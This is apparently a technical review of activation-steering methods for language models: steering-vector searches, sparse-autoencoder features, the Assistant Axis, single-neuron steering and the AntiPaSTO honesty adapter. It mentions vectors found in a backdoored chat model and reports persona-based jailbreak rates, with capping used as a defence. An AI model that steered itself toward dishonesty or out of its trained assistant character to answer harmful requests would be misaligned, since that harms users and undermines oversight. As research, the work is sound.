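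### Why someone still has to read the outputs

Each of these searches scores a vector by the size or direction of a numerical change. A vector that makes the model reason in steps can score as well as one that makes it ramble off topic, and telling them apart requires reading the outputs.

Reading the outputs takes time. Only one of the 100 vectors trained on the backdoored chat model produced the cheese message, so a person checking them in random order would read about 50 outputs on average before finding it. One answer per vector also isn't enough to show what the vector does. Mack and Turner learned that the Minecraft vector set a general context, and didn't only affect its training prompt, by asking the steered model about cats, wolves and diamonds.

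Other models can do some of this work, as Gemini did for the adapters. But the reader then depends on which differences the judging model selects as important, and Mallavarapu and Gu's judge had only one word for each. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) trains a small adapter so that a model can describe a vector from its own activations. This replaces a search for each vector's scale, which often has to fall in a narrow range. The adapter is trained on pairs of vectors and labels, so this kind of automatic naming needs directions that already have names.

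These searches are therefore a poor way to steer a model towards a chosen value. A developer who wants a model to put honesty above tact can't specify that in the search. The developer could generate 512 vectors and test each on dilemmas where the two conflict, but someone would have to label which choice counts as honest, and the developer would then use those labels to select the vector. The search might also fail to produce a suitable vector. The experiments above found vectors for game settings, languages, formats and tones, but didn't test whether a vector changes which consideration the model favours when two conflict.

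Mack and Turner suggest first running the search on a few prompts to see which behaviours a model can be steered towards, then building a larger set of contrasting examples for the behaviours that matter.

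## Directions learned from large collections of unlabelled activations

Mack and Turner's method needs a new search for each set of prompts. Researchers can instead search once, in advance. They record a model's activations while it processes a large body of text, learn a catalogue of directions that recur in those activations, and name the directions. Someone who wants to steer the model can then look up a direction by name. Nobody has to label the text, but people still make choices at most of the other steps.

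### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Each neuron in a feed-forward network computes one number from the activation, then adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by that number. These fixed directions are the obvious candidates for reuse, but many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, where a network with more concepts to represent than neurons stores them as overlapping directions that each involve many neurons.

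A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z, with one number for each feature:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a learned matrix, b_enc is a learned list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the list:

ĥ = b_dec + Σ_f z_f d_f

where d_f is the decoder direction of feature f and b_dec is another offset. Training adjusts all of these to minimise, on average over the recorded activations,

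loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_f z_f

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which grows as the rebuilt activation moves away from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, which every active feature adds to, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The decoder directions are kept at length one because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the numbers in z tiny and the directions long.

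Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has learned three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation exactly as 3 of the first plus 4 of the second, or as 5 of the third alone. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. The penalty also shrinks the feature's value slightly, because the loss is lowest at 4.95, not 5. Some newer designs avoid this shrinkage, including TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest values, and JumpReLU autoencoders, which set values below a learned threshold to zero and leave the others unchanged.

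Researchers split one layer of 512 neurons into over 4,000 features, and later extracted about 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, according to *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026).

The catalogue depends on the text, the number of features and the λ that people choose. In *understanding and steering llama 3*, Goodfire describes trying several datasets for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and settling on a collection of chatbot conversations because it gave the most effective features for chat. There doesn't seem to be a single correct catalogue. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams mapping the same model came up with different features.

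### From a feature to a steering vector

Steering with a feature takes only its decoder direction:

h′ = h + αd_f

In May 2024, Anthropic added the vector for a Golden Gate Bridge feature to the model's internal representation of every word and let the public use the resulting chatbot for 24 hours (Lee, 2024, *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*). The chatbot mentioned the bridge in its answer to any question.

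A common alternative is to clamp the feature, setting it to a fixed value c by adding (c − z_f)d_f. If c is 5, clamping lowers the feature by 3 where its value is 8 and raises it by 5 where its value is 0. The same setting therefore weakens the concept in some contexts and strengthens it in others, so results from clamping aren't interchangeable with results from adding a constant multiple of d_f.

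Because there can be thousands or millions of features, another language model usually names them. It reads passages that strongly activate a feature and proposes a description, and a scoring procedure checks how well the description fits the feature's activity on other passages. Goodfire labelled its Llama features with an automated pipeline. Neuronpedia (2026), a public catalogue, lists autoencoders for recent open models such as Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and OLMo 3, so many users don't need to train their own. It also lists AxBench, a benchmark on which simpler steering methods beat autoencoder features.

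The name given to a feature can be much more specific than what the feature responds to. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that researchers took to mean "God", but it responded to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no apparent connection.

### Steering moral judgements in Llama

A project that began at a hackathon used Goodfire's features to steer the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 on moral questions from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale and a longer benchmark built from it. Some questions asked about instrumental harm, such as whether it is acceptable to hurt one person to save many. Others asked about impartial beneficence, the idea that everyone's welfare counts equally. The models rated their agreement from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. People typically score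 around 4 on instrumental harm, while the unsteered models scored between 2 and 3.

To find features, the researchers asked chatbots for words related to morality, such as "altruism", "dignity" and "integrity". They took the ten features that each word activated most, leaving 59 after they removed a duplicate. They steered with these at strengths from −0.5 to +0.5 because larger values produced nonsense. Llama 3.3 was harder to steer than Llama 3.1, and its answers on instrumental harm changed much less than its answers on impartial beneficence.

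The newer model's low scores probably reflect a habit of rejecting uncomfortable statements as much as a firm principle against causing harm. The researchers tested this by reversing the questions. Instead of asking whether it is permissible to humiliate someone to stop him harming countless innocents, they asked whether it is necessary to risk that harm rather than humiliate him. Agreeing with the reversed claim counts as disagreeing with the original, so a rating of 2 becomes a 6. On most questions the model's score went from low to high, so it tended to disagree with both versions. Someone who thinks that humiliating the man is never permissible should agree that it is necessary to accept the risk. The model's answers to the reversed questions were also easier to steer.

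The features' names did not reliably predict their effects. Two features with similar labels related to fairness could differ greatly in how much they shifted the answers. The researchers also reported the largest change that any of the 59 features caused on each question, a measure that would rise with the number of features even if none had anything to do with morality. A comparison with 59 features about cooking, for example, would help to separate the effect of the features' moral content from the effect of their number.

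People supplied no preference labels here, but they chose the keywords with a chatbot's help, took the questions from a psychological scale, and used a scoring rule that defined which answer counted as utilitarian.

### Choosing features by what they do

The project on moral questions chose features by what activates them, as most people do, because that is what the labels describe. But the effect of steering depends on what the later layers do with the direction. In the toy model from the start of this report, suppose a feature with direction (1, 0) is active whenever the text is about France, and the read-out vector for the token "Paris" is (0, 1). Adding the feature at the last step wouldn't change the score of "Paris". Adding a feature with direction (0, 1) would raise it, whatever text activates that feature.

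Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, cites a 2025 paper by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov on choosing which features to steer with, *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. They score features by their effect on the model's output and steer with those that score well. Goodfire takes a related approach, using gradients to estimate which features contribute to an answer.

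*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) shows the difference with a single neuron. The researchers traced which neurons contributed most when a model had to go from a city to the capital of its state, such as from Dallas to Austin. One of the strongest had a label describing its input, the word "is" in phrases about state capitals. When they changed its strength, the model's top answer switched from the capital ("Austin") to the state ("Texas") in most examples, an effect its label would not have suggested.

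### Predicting side effects in advance

Steering with even a well-chosen feature can have side effects. Researchers usually check for them by steering with the feature on many texts, which is slow for thousands of features. Duan tested whether statistics that need no steering could predict these side effects, using 300 features in each of four models.

The study measured each feature's stability and collateral spread. Stability is how consistently the feature changes next-token scores across texts. For each text, Duan computed the cosine between the vector of score changes and the average change. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Collateral spread is the number of other features, a few layers later, that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the output.

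The predictors included how close the feature's direction is to other features' directions, which other features tend to be active with it, and how strongly its direction lines up with the read-out vectors of many tokens. A regression on these statistics ranked features much better than one that used only how often a feature is active. The rank correlation between predicted and measured stability ranged from 0.40 in Gemma 2 2B to 0.59 in Pythia 70M, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

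Duan then used the regression to rank features that had not been used to fit it, and steered on fresh texts with the features it predicted to be cleanest and messiest. The table gives the results of the main test for each model. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
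| GPT-2 small | 0.61 | 0.54 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68* | 0.71* |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17* | 0.21* | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22* | 0.21* | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The screening helped on both measures only in GPT-2, the oldest of the models. In Llama it cut collateral spread by about a quarter but did not improve stability. The best predictor also varied between models, so anyone who used the method would have to refit it for each one.

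The low stability figures for Gemma and Llama matter at least as much as the differences. In those models, the change that a feature causes on one text is only loosely aligned with its average change, even for the features that looked cleanest. The measure can also overstate stability because it ignores the sign of the cosine. A feature that raised a token's score on half of the texts and lowered it by a different amount on the rest could still count as perfectly stable.

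No person judged any output in this study. Duan supplied encyclopaedia text, a steering strength and the two definitions of a clean effect. Those definitions cover changes in scores and in other features, and a change in either may not make a noticeable difference to a reader.

### The Assistant Axis

An autoencoder learns thousands of narrow directions. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a few broad directions by having a model play many different characters and analysing how its activations varied.

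The researchers worked with Claude Sonnet 4 to draw up 275 roles, such as editor, gamer, ghost and hive, and five system prompts for each. Three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether each answer took on the character. The researchers averaged the activations over the answers that did to get a vector for each role, with separate vectors for full and partial role-play.

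Between 4 and 19 principal components explained 70% of the variation in these vectors. In all three models, the largest component ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as consultants and reviewers. Each role's position on this component was similar across the models, with correlations above 0.92. The models' normal behaviour as chat assistants was almost at the professional end of this component and in the middle of the others.

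Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation during normal answers minus the average of the vectors for full role-play. It is similar but not identical to the largest component, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer. They recommend using this difference instead of the largest component, which may not have the same meaning in another model.

Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to lose themselves in a role. Told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally named the company that built it. When steered, it said it was born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, the models often wrote mystical, theatrical prose. Conversations about emotional problems or the model's own nature also moved the models away from the Assistant end of the axis without any steering, while coding and writing tasks kept them near it. Models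 that had moved further away were more likely to answer a harmful request on the next turn, though the role mattered too. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

To keep a model in its normal range, Lu and colleagues cap its activations:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest value the researchers allow along it. Suppose v = (0, 1) and τ = 2. The activation (3, 1) has a value of 1 along the axis, so the formula raises it to (3, 2). The activation (3, 4) already has a value of 4, so the formula leaves it unchanged. Adding a fixed vector would have moved both, even though the second needed no correction. Im and Li's mean-difference vectors overshot for this reason.

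They set τ at the 25th percentile of values across 912,000 answers, which is also roughly the average for normal answers, and applied the cap at 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama. They tested it on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. Without capping, prompts like these produced harmful answers between 65% and 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% when the model got the harmful question alone. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence did not fall overall.

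The effect is large for one direction, but a 60% cut from rates like those would still leave about a quarter to a third of the answers harmful. The researchers also chose the layers and the threshold by comparing many settings on the same kinds of test, so a new user may get a slightly worse trade-off than the one reported.

The method needs no preference labels, though people and models supplied the list of characters, the questions and the judgement of which answers fitted a role. The axis also points towards the Assistant character that developers trained, and that training can include human feedback. Part of the axis exists before this training, however. When the researchers added it to models that had not yet been trained this way, the models described themselves more often as therapists and consultants, and less often in spiritual terms. Capping activations therefore keeps a model close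 to a character that already exists, and developers can't use it to choose a different one.

### Do single neurons already have one meaning?

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders because they thought individual neurons mixed too many concepts to interpret. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in an essay that this was mostly a misreading. The essay attracted a lot of attention because he had helped establish the earlier view.

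Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now says that it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Neurons in language models can change what they respond to during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation, and thinks it explains most cases where a neuron seemed to respond to an arbitrary mix of things.

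A neuron's value can be positive or negative, and each side, called a pole, can have a different meaning. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In GPT-2 XL, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. In 2023, he had interpreted 1.7% of that model's neurons.

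Part of that jump comes from better tools and part from a looser standard. Zvi Mowshowitz, on the blog thezvi, considers the work a real advance but objects that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning and that several of its examples still look mixed, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He also worries that explaining most of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, with a technical paper to follow.

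The looser standard matters because people can find something in common in almost any set of examples if they look long enough. The V-shape account is convincing because it also predicts which new images should leave the neuron inactive, and it would be worth testing the language neurons the same way. Even with that test, the audit would show only what activates a neuron, and a neuron with one clear trigger could still affect the output in several ways.

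### Pushing one neuron

Steering a single neuron is the same operation as adding a steering vector. The neuron always adds the same direction to the residual stream, so raising its value by a fixed amount adds a fixed vector. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, raise the neuron's value by

Δa = d · m / ‖w‖

where w is the direction the neuron writes, m is the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, and d is the dose. If m is 50 and w has a length of 2, a dose of 0.3 raises the neuron's value by 7.5 and adds a vector of length 15, which is 30% of the typical length. The scaling makes doses comparable between neurons.

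They wanted a chat character who behaves like a distant crush, guarded but occasionally warm. They first tried four published recipes that each steer one neuron, but none worked. The "Partner" neuron made the model insert the word "partner", "Sleepy" brought up sleep, and "Secret obsession" produced repetitive nonsense. They then wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages, compared the activations, and chose neuron 7515 in layer 9 of Qwen3.5-4B.

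Three language models rated how distant the replies were on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which had been steered. The average rating was about 1.1 without steering and between 2.6 and 3.0 with the neuron at a dose of 0.3. Pushing three randomly chosen neurons from the same layer equally hard gave averages between 1.2 and 2.0. A random push evidently makes this character somewhat colder too, so the fair measure of the effect is the gap between the chosen neuron and the random ones. In a blind comparison, a human reviewer judged many of the pairs about equally distant, but picked the steered reply as more distant when there was a difference.

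Steering the neuron also changed more than the character's tone. When asked for 9 times 6, the character gave the answer in only one of three trials at that dose, and sometimes replied "Who cares about math". With the random neurons, it answered correctly in eight of nine trials. Chawla and Dhiman did not compare the neuron with an ordinary steering vector or with a prompt that describes the character. Their method uses no preference labels, but it relies on 16 replies they wrote by hand, so it is a contrast-pair method whose vector is confined to one neuron.

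An online library goes further by using no target. Its creators raised and then lowered the activation of each of a model's 442,368 feed-forward neurons, one neuron at a time, and asked "Who are you?" after each change. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off topic. Visitors can search the replies and see which layers the personas come from.

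Like MELBO, this method searches for any unusual behaviour, but it tries every neuron instead of optimising a vector. The creators supplied one question, a size for the push and the categories for sorting the replies. Because every reply answers the same question, the library can't show what a neuron does in other conversations. A neuron that gives the model a pirate persona when someone asks its name might do nothing when they ask for help with a tax form. Judging by the "Partner" neuron, some of these personas would be reduced to a few repeated words.

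## Training a steering adapter from two contrasting words

A mean difference shows where two groups of activations lie, and an autoencoder feature shows a pattern that recurs in them. With either one, researchers find out only afterwards whether moving the activations changes the model's answers. AntiPaSTO, the method in Clark's paper, is meant to include this check in training, which uses gradient descent to fit a small adapter with an adjustable strength α. Of the settings +1 and −1, one should make the model more honest and the other less honest, while α = 0 leaves its behavior unchanged.

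### Prompts that stop before the answer

Training uses 800 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair share a template and a sentence and differ in one word, as in "You are honest... What is the capital of France?" and "You are dishonest... What is the capital of France?". The model processes both prompts but generates no answer. If it continued, it might answer "Paris" to one and "Berlin" to the other. Clark reports that the activations at the end of the two prompts are about 95% the same, and argues that the remaining difference must therefore contain whatever makes the two answers differ.

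This argument isn't quite right, because attention gives every new token access to the earlier ones, including the word "dishonest". Some of the information could stay at that word and never reach the last token. Clark calls the argument a simplifying assumption and lists the neglected attention pathway among the method's limitations. Stopping early is practical, though, because nobody has to write, generate or compare answers.

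### Rewarding opposite shifts

The method starts from the gap between the two activations when the adapter is off:

d = h_honest(0) − h_dishonest(0)

The adapter changes this gap. The shift at each strength is the new gap minus the old one:

δ₊ = [h_honest(+1) − h_dishonest(+1)] − d
δ₋ = [h_honest(−1) − h_dishonest(−1)] − d

In the two-number toy model, suppose the honest prompt gives (3, 1) and the dishonest one (2.9, 1.1), so that d = (0.1, −0.1). If α = +1 widens the gap to (0.3, −0.3), then δ₊ = (0.2, −0.2), which points the same way as d. If α = −1 reverses the gap to (−0.1, 0.1), then δ₋ = (−0.2, 0.2), which points the opposite way. Training aims for this pattern, and measures it with

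a = cos(δ₊, d) × cos(δ₋, d) × concentration

The cosines are 1 and −1 in the toy case. A more realistic adapter might reach 0.8 and −0.7, and their product, −0.56, is the alignment term. If both shifts pointed the same way as d, with cosines of 0.8 and 0.7, the term would be +0.56 and the loss would rise. Cosines of −0.7 and 0.8 also give −0.56, so the loss does not determine which strength becomes the honest one. Identifying the sign therefore requires a few labelled examples afterwards.

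The concentration factor is the share of δ₊'s length that lies within a small set of chosen directions, multiplied by the same share for δ₋. With shares of 90% and 80%, the factor is 0.72 and a is −0.40. The factor guards against an adapter that pushes the two activations apart along an unused direction, which makes its shifts much longer without adding anything inside the chosen set. If both shares are 1%, the factor is 0.0001 and the reward is almost zero.

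Clark looks for directions, eight by default, that meet three conditions: the two prompts differ along them, the adapter's layers can write to them, and the model computes something along them in its middle layers but drops it before the output. Clark includes the last condition in the hope that the model represents honest answers it doesn't give. The loss also gives more weight to directions along which the gap at α = +1 differs cleanly from the gap at α = −1.

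The final projection loss is

L = symlog(a + m + max(0, a + m)²)

where m is a margin and symlog(x) is the logarithm of 1 + |x| with the sign of x. With m = 0, an a of −0.40 gives a loss of −0.34, and an a of +0.40 gives 0.44. Every factor in a is a ratio, so a tiny shift in the right direction scores as well as a large one. The pressure to make the effect big enough to matter has to come from elsewhere in the training objective.

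### The limit on next-word probabilities

An adapter could produce perfectly opposite shifts and still wreck the model's writing. To prevent this, training compares the steered model's next-word probabilities q with the original ones, p, at each token:

TV = ½ Σ |q(y) − p(y)|

This quantity, the total variation, is the amount of probability that has moved from some words to others. The limit on it depends on how uncertain the original model was, measured by its entropy H:

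θ = 0.3 √(H + 0.1)

Suppose the original model gives "Yes" a probability of 60% and "No" 40%. The entropy is 0.67 and the limit is 0.26, so the adapter can swap the two probabilities, a total variation of 0.20, without penalty. If the original model is 99% sure of "Yes", the entropy is 0.06 and the limit is 0.12, so a total variation of 0.20 incurs a penalty. The adapter can therefore change uncertain answers more freely than confident ones. The penalty rises steeply as the total variation goes from the limit towards 1, and training combines the token penalties so that many good words cannot mask one incoherent word.

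Clark argues that the limit also protects longer texts, since the chance that steered and unsteered texts diverge is at most the sum of the limits over all tokens. But θ is never below 0.095, so after 11 tokens the sum exceeds 1 and no longer restricts the text. Clark also derives a bound on perplexity, but a limit on total variation can't provide one. A word with a probability of 5% could drop to almost zero without exceeding the limit, making any text that contains it extremely improbable. The limit also applies only to the training prompts, so the model can exceed it on new questions. The method's coherence is best judged from the steered model's outputs.

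### The ordering constraint and its undefined tokens

The remaining constraint checks that α changes what the model would say. It uses a preference gap, the log probability of a "chosen" token minus that of a "rejected" token:

g(α) = log P(y_chosen) − log P(y_rejected)

One strength must raise this gap above its value at α = 0 and the other lower it. If the gap is 0.5 at α = 0, then gaps of 1.2 at α = +1 and 0.1 at α = −1 satisfy the constraint. Gaps of 1.2 and 0.9 break it, because both strengths have made the model more certain of the answer it already favoured. The changes must also exceed a margin, which grows with the model's uncertainty, so that steering has a sizeable effect. The constraint applies only from halfway through training. Without that delay, the method's score fell from about 15 to less than 1.

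Clark never defines the "chosen" and "rejected" tokens. Those terms come from preference training, and if the tokens came from labelled answers, the method would depend on labels. They probably come from the prompts' own text or from the model's predictions, because the pseudocode computes the gap from the honest and dishonest prompts alone and Clark says that training generates no completions. Anyone reproducing the method or verifying that it is label-free would have to check the code.

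### Rotating what a layer reads

The adapter changes weights in the parts of the network that write to the residual stream, the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps. Singular value decomposition splits such a weight matrix W into three factors, U S Vᵀ. The columns of V are the directions that the layer reads in its input, S says how strongly it responds to each, and the columns of U are the directions that it writes in response. AntiPaSTO leaves U alone and changes the other two:

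W(α) = U (S + α ΔS) R(α) Vᵀ + W_rest

R(α) is a rotation, ΔS is a small learned change in the strengths, and W_rest is the part of the matrix outside the 128 singular directions that the adapter edits. The formula for R guarantees that the rotation at −α exactly undoes the rotation at α.

Suppose a layer reads its input along the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), multiplies the two components by 2 and 1, and writes each back in the same direction. Without the adapter, an input of (1, 0) gives (2, 0). If the adapter rotates by 30 degrees at α = +1, the layer reads the input as (0.87, 0.5) and writes (1.73, 0.5). At α = −1 it writes (1.73, −0.5). The second number rises in one case and falls in the other, as intended, but the first falls by 0.27 both times. This side effect grows with the angle, so Clark caps the rotation, giving the limit as 60 degrees in one passage and 90 in another.

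The rotation's effect depends on the input, unlike a steering vector's. Training takes about an hour on one high-end chip for a 4-billion-parameter model, while computing a mean difference takes seconds. Each new value needs its own adapter.

### A test built from moral dilemmas

If the adapter has only learned to recognise the phrase "You are honest", it should have no effect on questions without that phrase. Clark therefore tested it on dilemmas from *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024), a dataset of everyday dilemmas with no right answers. Chiu, Jiang and Choi had GPT-4 write over 50,000 dilemmas and kept 1,360, with 80 from each of 17 topics. In one, you are a guest at dinner, your friend has worked hard on a dish you dislike, and you must decide whether to eat it. GPT-4 also described the bad consequences of each choice, listed the people affected, and named the values behind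 each option, such as care for eating the dish and honesty for refusing it.

To check whether these dilemmas resemble real ones, Chiu and colleagues compared 90 of them with 30 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They judged about half of the dilemmas to be similar to the posts. This is a modest check, since they made the judgments themselves and had already picked the three closest dilemmas for each post.

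Each option in a dilemma usually represents several values. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) describes a dilemma from the dataset in which Emma must decide whether to reveal her health status publicly. Revealing it represents honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love, while keeping it private represents self, independence and privacy. A model that switches to choosing disclosure has moved towards honesty, but equally towards courage and love. Only a pattern across many dilemmas could show which value caused the switch.

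Prompts are a weak way to change these choices. Chiu and colleagues used system prompts to tell GPT-4-turbo which value to favour, but its choices didn't follow the instructions. Beating simple prompts here is therefore a low bar, though it may be one that matters in practice.

Clark calculated the score using only the dilemmas in which the reader faces the choice, a subset of the full 1,360. The model must answer "Yes" or "No" to a proposed action, such as reporting a colleague who uses company resources for a personal project. Honesty conflicts with another marked value in 145 of the questions, including self-interest in 52, patience in 27 and loyalty in 18. Clark also added control questions, on topics such as arithmetic and favourite colours, which should get the same answers at every steering strength.

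### Steering F1 and the headline result

Clark found no existing measure of two-way changes in values and designed one, called Steering F1. A flip is a change of answer between "Yes" and "No". The net number of correct flips is the number in the intended direction minus the number in the wrong direction, or zero if the wrong ones are in the majority. Then

precision = net correct flips / (net correct flips + control flips)
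recall = net correct flips / honesty questions
Steering F1 = 100 × 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Another factor lowers the score when "probability mass" is low. This quantity probably measures how much probability stays on "Yes" and "No" rather than on other words. Clark describes the factor as a penalty for weak effects, but a baseline that changed no answers has a value of 0.99.

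Each flip also counts in proportion to the model's confidence before steering, measured in log-odds. If the original answers to two questions had log-odds of 2 and 0.2 (probabilities of 88% and 55%), flipping the first counts ten times as much as flipping the second.

On Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, AntiPaSTO scored an average of 31.2 over three random starting points (standard deviation 5.3). Simple prompts such as "You are dishonest" scored 4.5. The ratio of these two scores is the factor of 6.9 in Clark's headline claim that the method beats prompting. Clark tested only simple prompts and left prompts engineered for the task to future work.

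The baseline that steers with a principal component or mean difference scored 0.0 because it changed no answers on the honesty questions or the controls. This suggests that the vector was too weak, since a strong enough vector changes some answers, even if only by turning them into nonsense. Clark takes the score as evidence that arithmetic can't find a controllable direction, but it is little evidence of what a tuned vector would do.

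Honesty was the only value tested at first. In the abstract of the version presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Clark reports that AntiPaSTO won on five of six value axes. Clark also says the evidence that steering works where prompting triggers refusal is preliminary, and the title refers to "honesty steering" where an earlier one referred to "steering of moral reasoning". Both changes make the claims more modest, which is sensible given the raw results.

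### Recomputing the score from the raw flips

Clark publishes the unweighted flip rates for every model so that readers can compute other scores. For Gemma 3 1B, the adapter flipped 29.9% of the honesty answers in the right direction and 1.9% in the wrong one, for a net rate of 28.0%. It also flipped 47.0% of the control answers. Leaving out the confidence weights and the probability-mass factor,

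precision = 28.0 / (28.0 + 47.0) = 0.37
recall = 0.28
score = 100 × 2 × 0.37 × 0.28 / (0.37 + 0.28) ≈ 32

Simple prompts flipped 10.0% correctly, 1.3% wrongly and 13.4% of the controls:

precision = 8.7 / (8.7 + 13.4) = 0.39
recall = 0.087
score = 100 × 2 × 0.39 × 0.087 / (0.39 + 0.087) ≈ 14

Without confidence weighting, the adapter still outperforms prompts, but by a factor of 2.2 instead of 6.9. Weighting lowers the adapter's net flip rate only from 28.0% to 25.3%, but it lowers the rate for prompts from 8.7% to 2.5%. Prompts evidently changed mostly doubtful answers, while the adapter changed confident ones too. Counting confident flips more heavily is defensible because they are harder to produce. But a flip on a close call still changes the advice a person gets, and the factor of 6.9 depends on giving most of those flips almost no weight.

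The control questions are a bigger problem than the weighting. The adapter changed 47.0% of the control answers, which it should have left alone, a higher rate than on the honesty questions. Some of these changes are harmless, because a model with no real preference between blue and red is easy to push toward either answer. But prompts changed only 13.4%, so the adapter was less precise on this measure. A forum post by the author gives lower figures for the same experiment, 2.1% for the adapter and 8.2% for prompts, which would reverse that conclusion. The post's other rates of changed answers match the paper's. Neither version mentions the discrepancy, but the paper's full table is safer to rely on because it covers every model.

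Steering F1 also penalizes control flips surprisingly little. At the adapter's net rate of 28.0%, a method that flipped no control answers would score 44 without the weights, and one that flipped all of them would still score 25. Anyone who wants honesty steering that doesn't disturb arithmetic would want a harsher penalty.

One run on OLMo 3 7B Think, a model trained to reason, suggests that the disturbance extends beyond colours. When α on the honesty axis went from −1 to +1, the score for honest answers rose from −0.2 to 0.6. Both control scores rose by more, from −0.3 to 0.7 for correct maths answers and from 1.4 to 3.0 for one of two arbitrary preferences. Clark calls this a clean example run.

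Prompting looks bad in that run for a different reason. The honest and dishonest personas both scored −0.4, below the neutral prompt's 0.3. When told to be dishonest, the model tended to announce that it was playing a dishonest person and discuss the role. The steered model had no role to comment on, which is the best argument for the method, since anyone testing how a model behaves when it is less honest would prefer to see the behaviour without the commentary.

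The longest worked example in the paper doesn't show a change in behaviour. The model must say whether to tell a white lie after arriving late to work because of a party, and it recommends the lie at all three adapter strengths. Clark describes the adapter's scores for telling the lie as changing smoothly and monotonically with α, but they fall from 1.125 at α = −1 to 0.625 at 0, then rise to 1.000 at +1. The score for lying is highest at α = −1, the setting meant to make the model honest.

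### Which parts do the work

Clark removed or replaced one component at a time, again on Gemma 3 1B and in most cases with three random starting points. The table gives the mean Steering F1 and its standard deviation.

| Version | Steering F1 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 21.4 ± 5.5 |
| No weighting of the loss directions | 14.2 ± 6.4 |
| Rotation only, no change in strengths | 10.7 ± 7.3 |
| Random directions in the loss | 8.3 ± 7.6 |
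| No limit on next-word probabilities | 5.2 ± 3.8 |
| Random choice of which singular directions to edit | 1.8 ± 1.7 |
| LoRA in place of the rotation adapter | 1.0 ± 0.5 |
| Change in strengths only, no rotation | 0.2 (two runs) |

The full method scores 21.4 here and 31.2 in the headline result, on the same model and with the same number of starting points. If 21.4 is the fairer estimate, the advantage over simple prompts falls from 6.9 to 4.8, even with the confidence weights. The difference between the two scores may come from different settings or from chance, since runs typically differ by 5 to 7 points.

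Noise that large makes the middle of the table hard to interpret. The drop from 21.4 to 14.2 is about as big as the usual difference between two runs of the same version. The drops to 1.8 and below are far bigger than that, so the rotation and the choice of singular directions clearly matter. The result without the probability limit also fits the account of how adapters cheat. Clark says elsewhere that the special adapter may be unnecessary, which is odd because replacing it with LoRA removed nearly all of the effect.

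### Other models and the failure on Llama

The next table lists the reported scores for eight models alongside the same scores computed from unweighted flips and without the probability-mass factor. An asterisk marks models above 4 billion parameters, for which Clark reports the best adapter from a limited search over settings.

| Model | AntiPaSTO, reported | Simple prompts, reported | AntiPaSTO, unweighted | Simple prompts, unweighted |
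|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 38.7 | 0.0 | 48 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 31.2 | 4.5 | 32 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.5 | 0.6 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B* | 43.9 | 17.2 | 41 | 9 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 11.2 | 0.0 | 17 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 2.6 | 16 | 5 |
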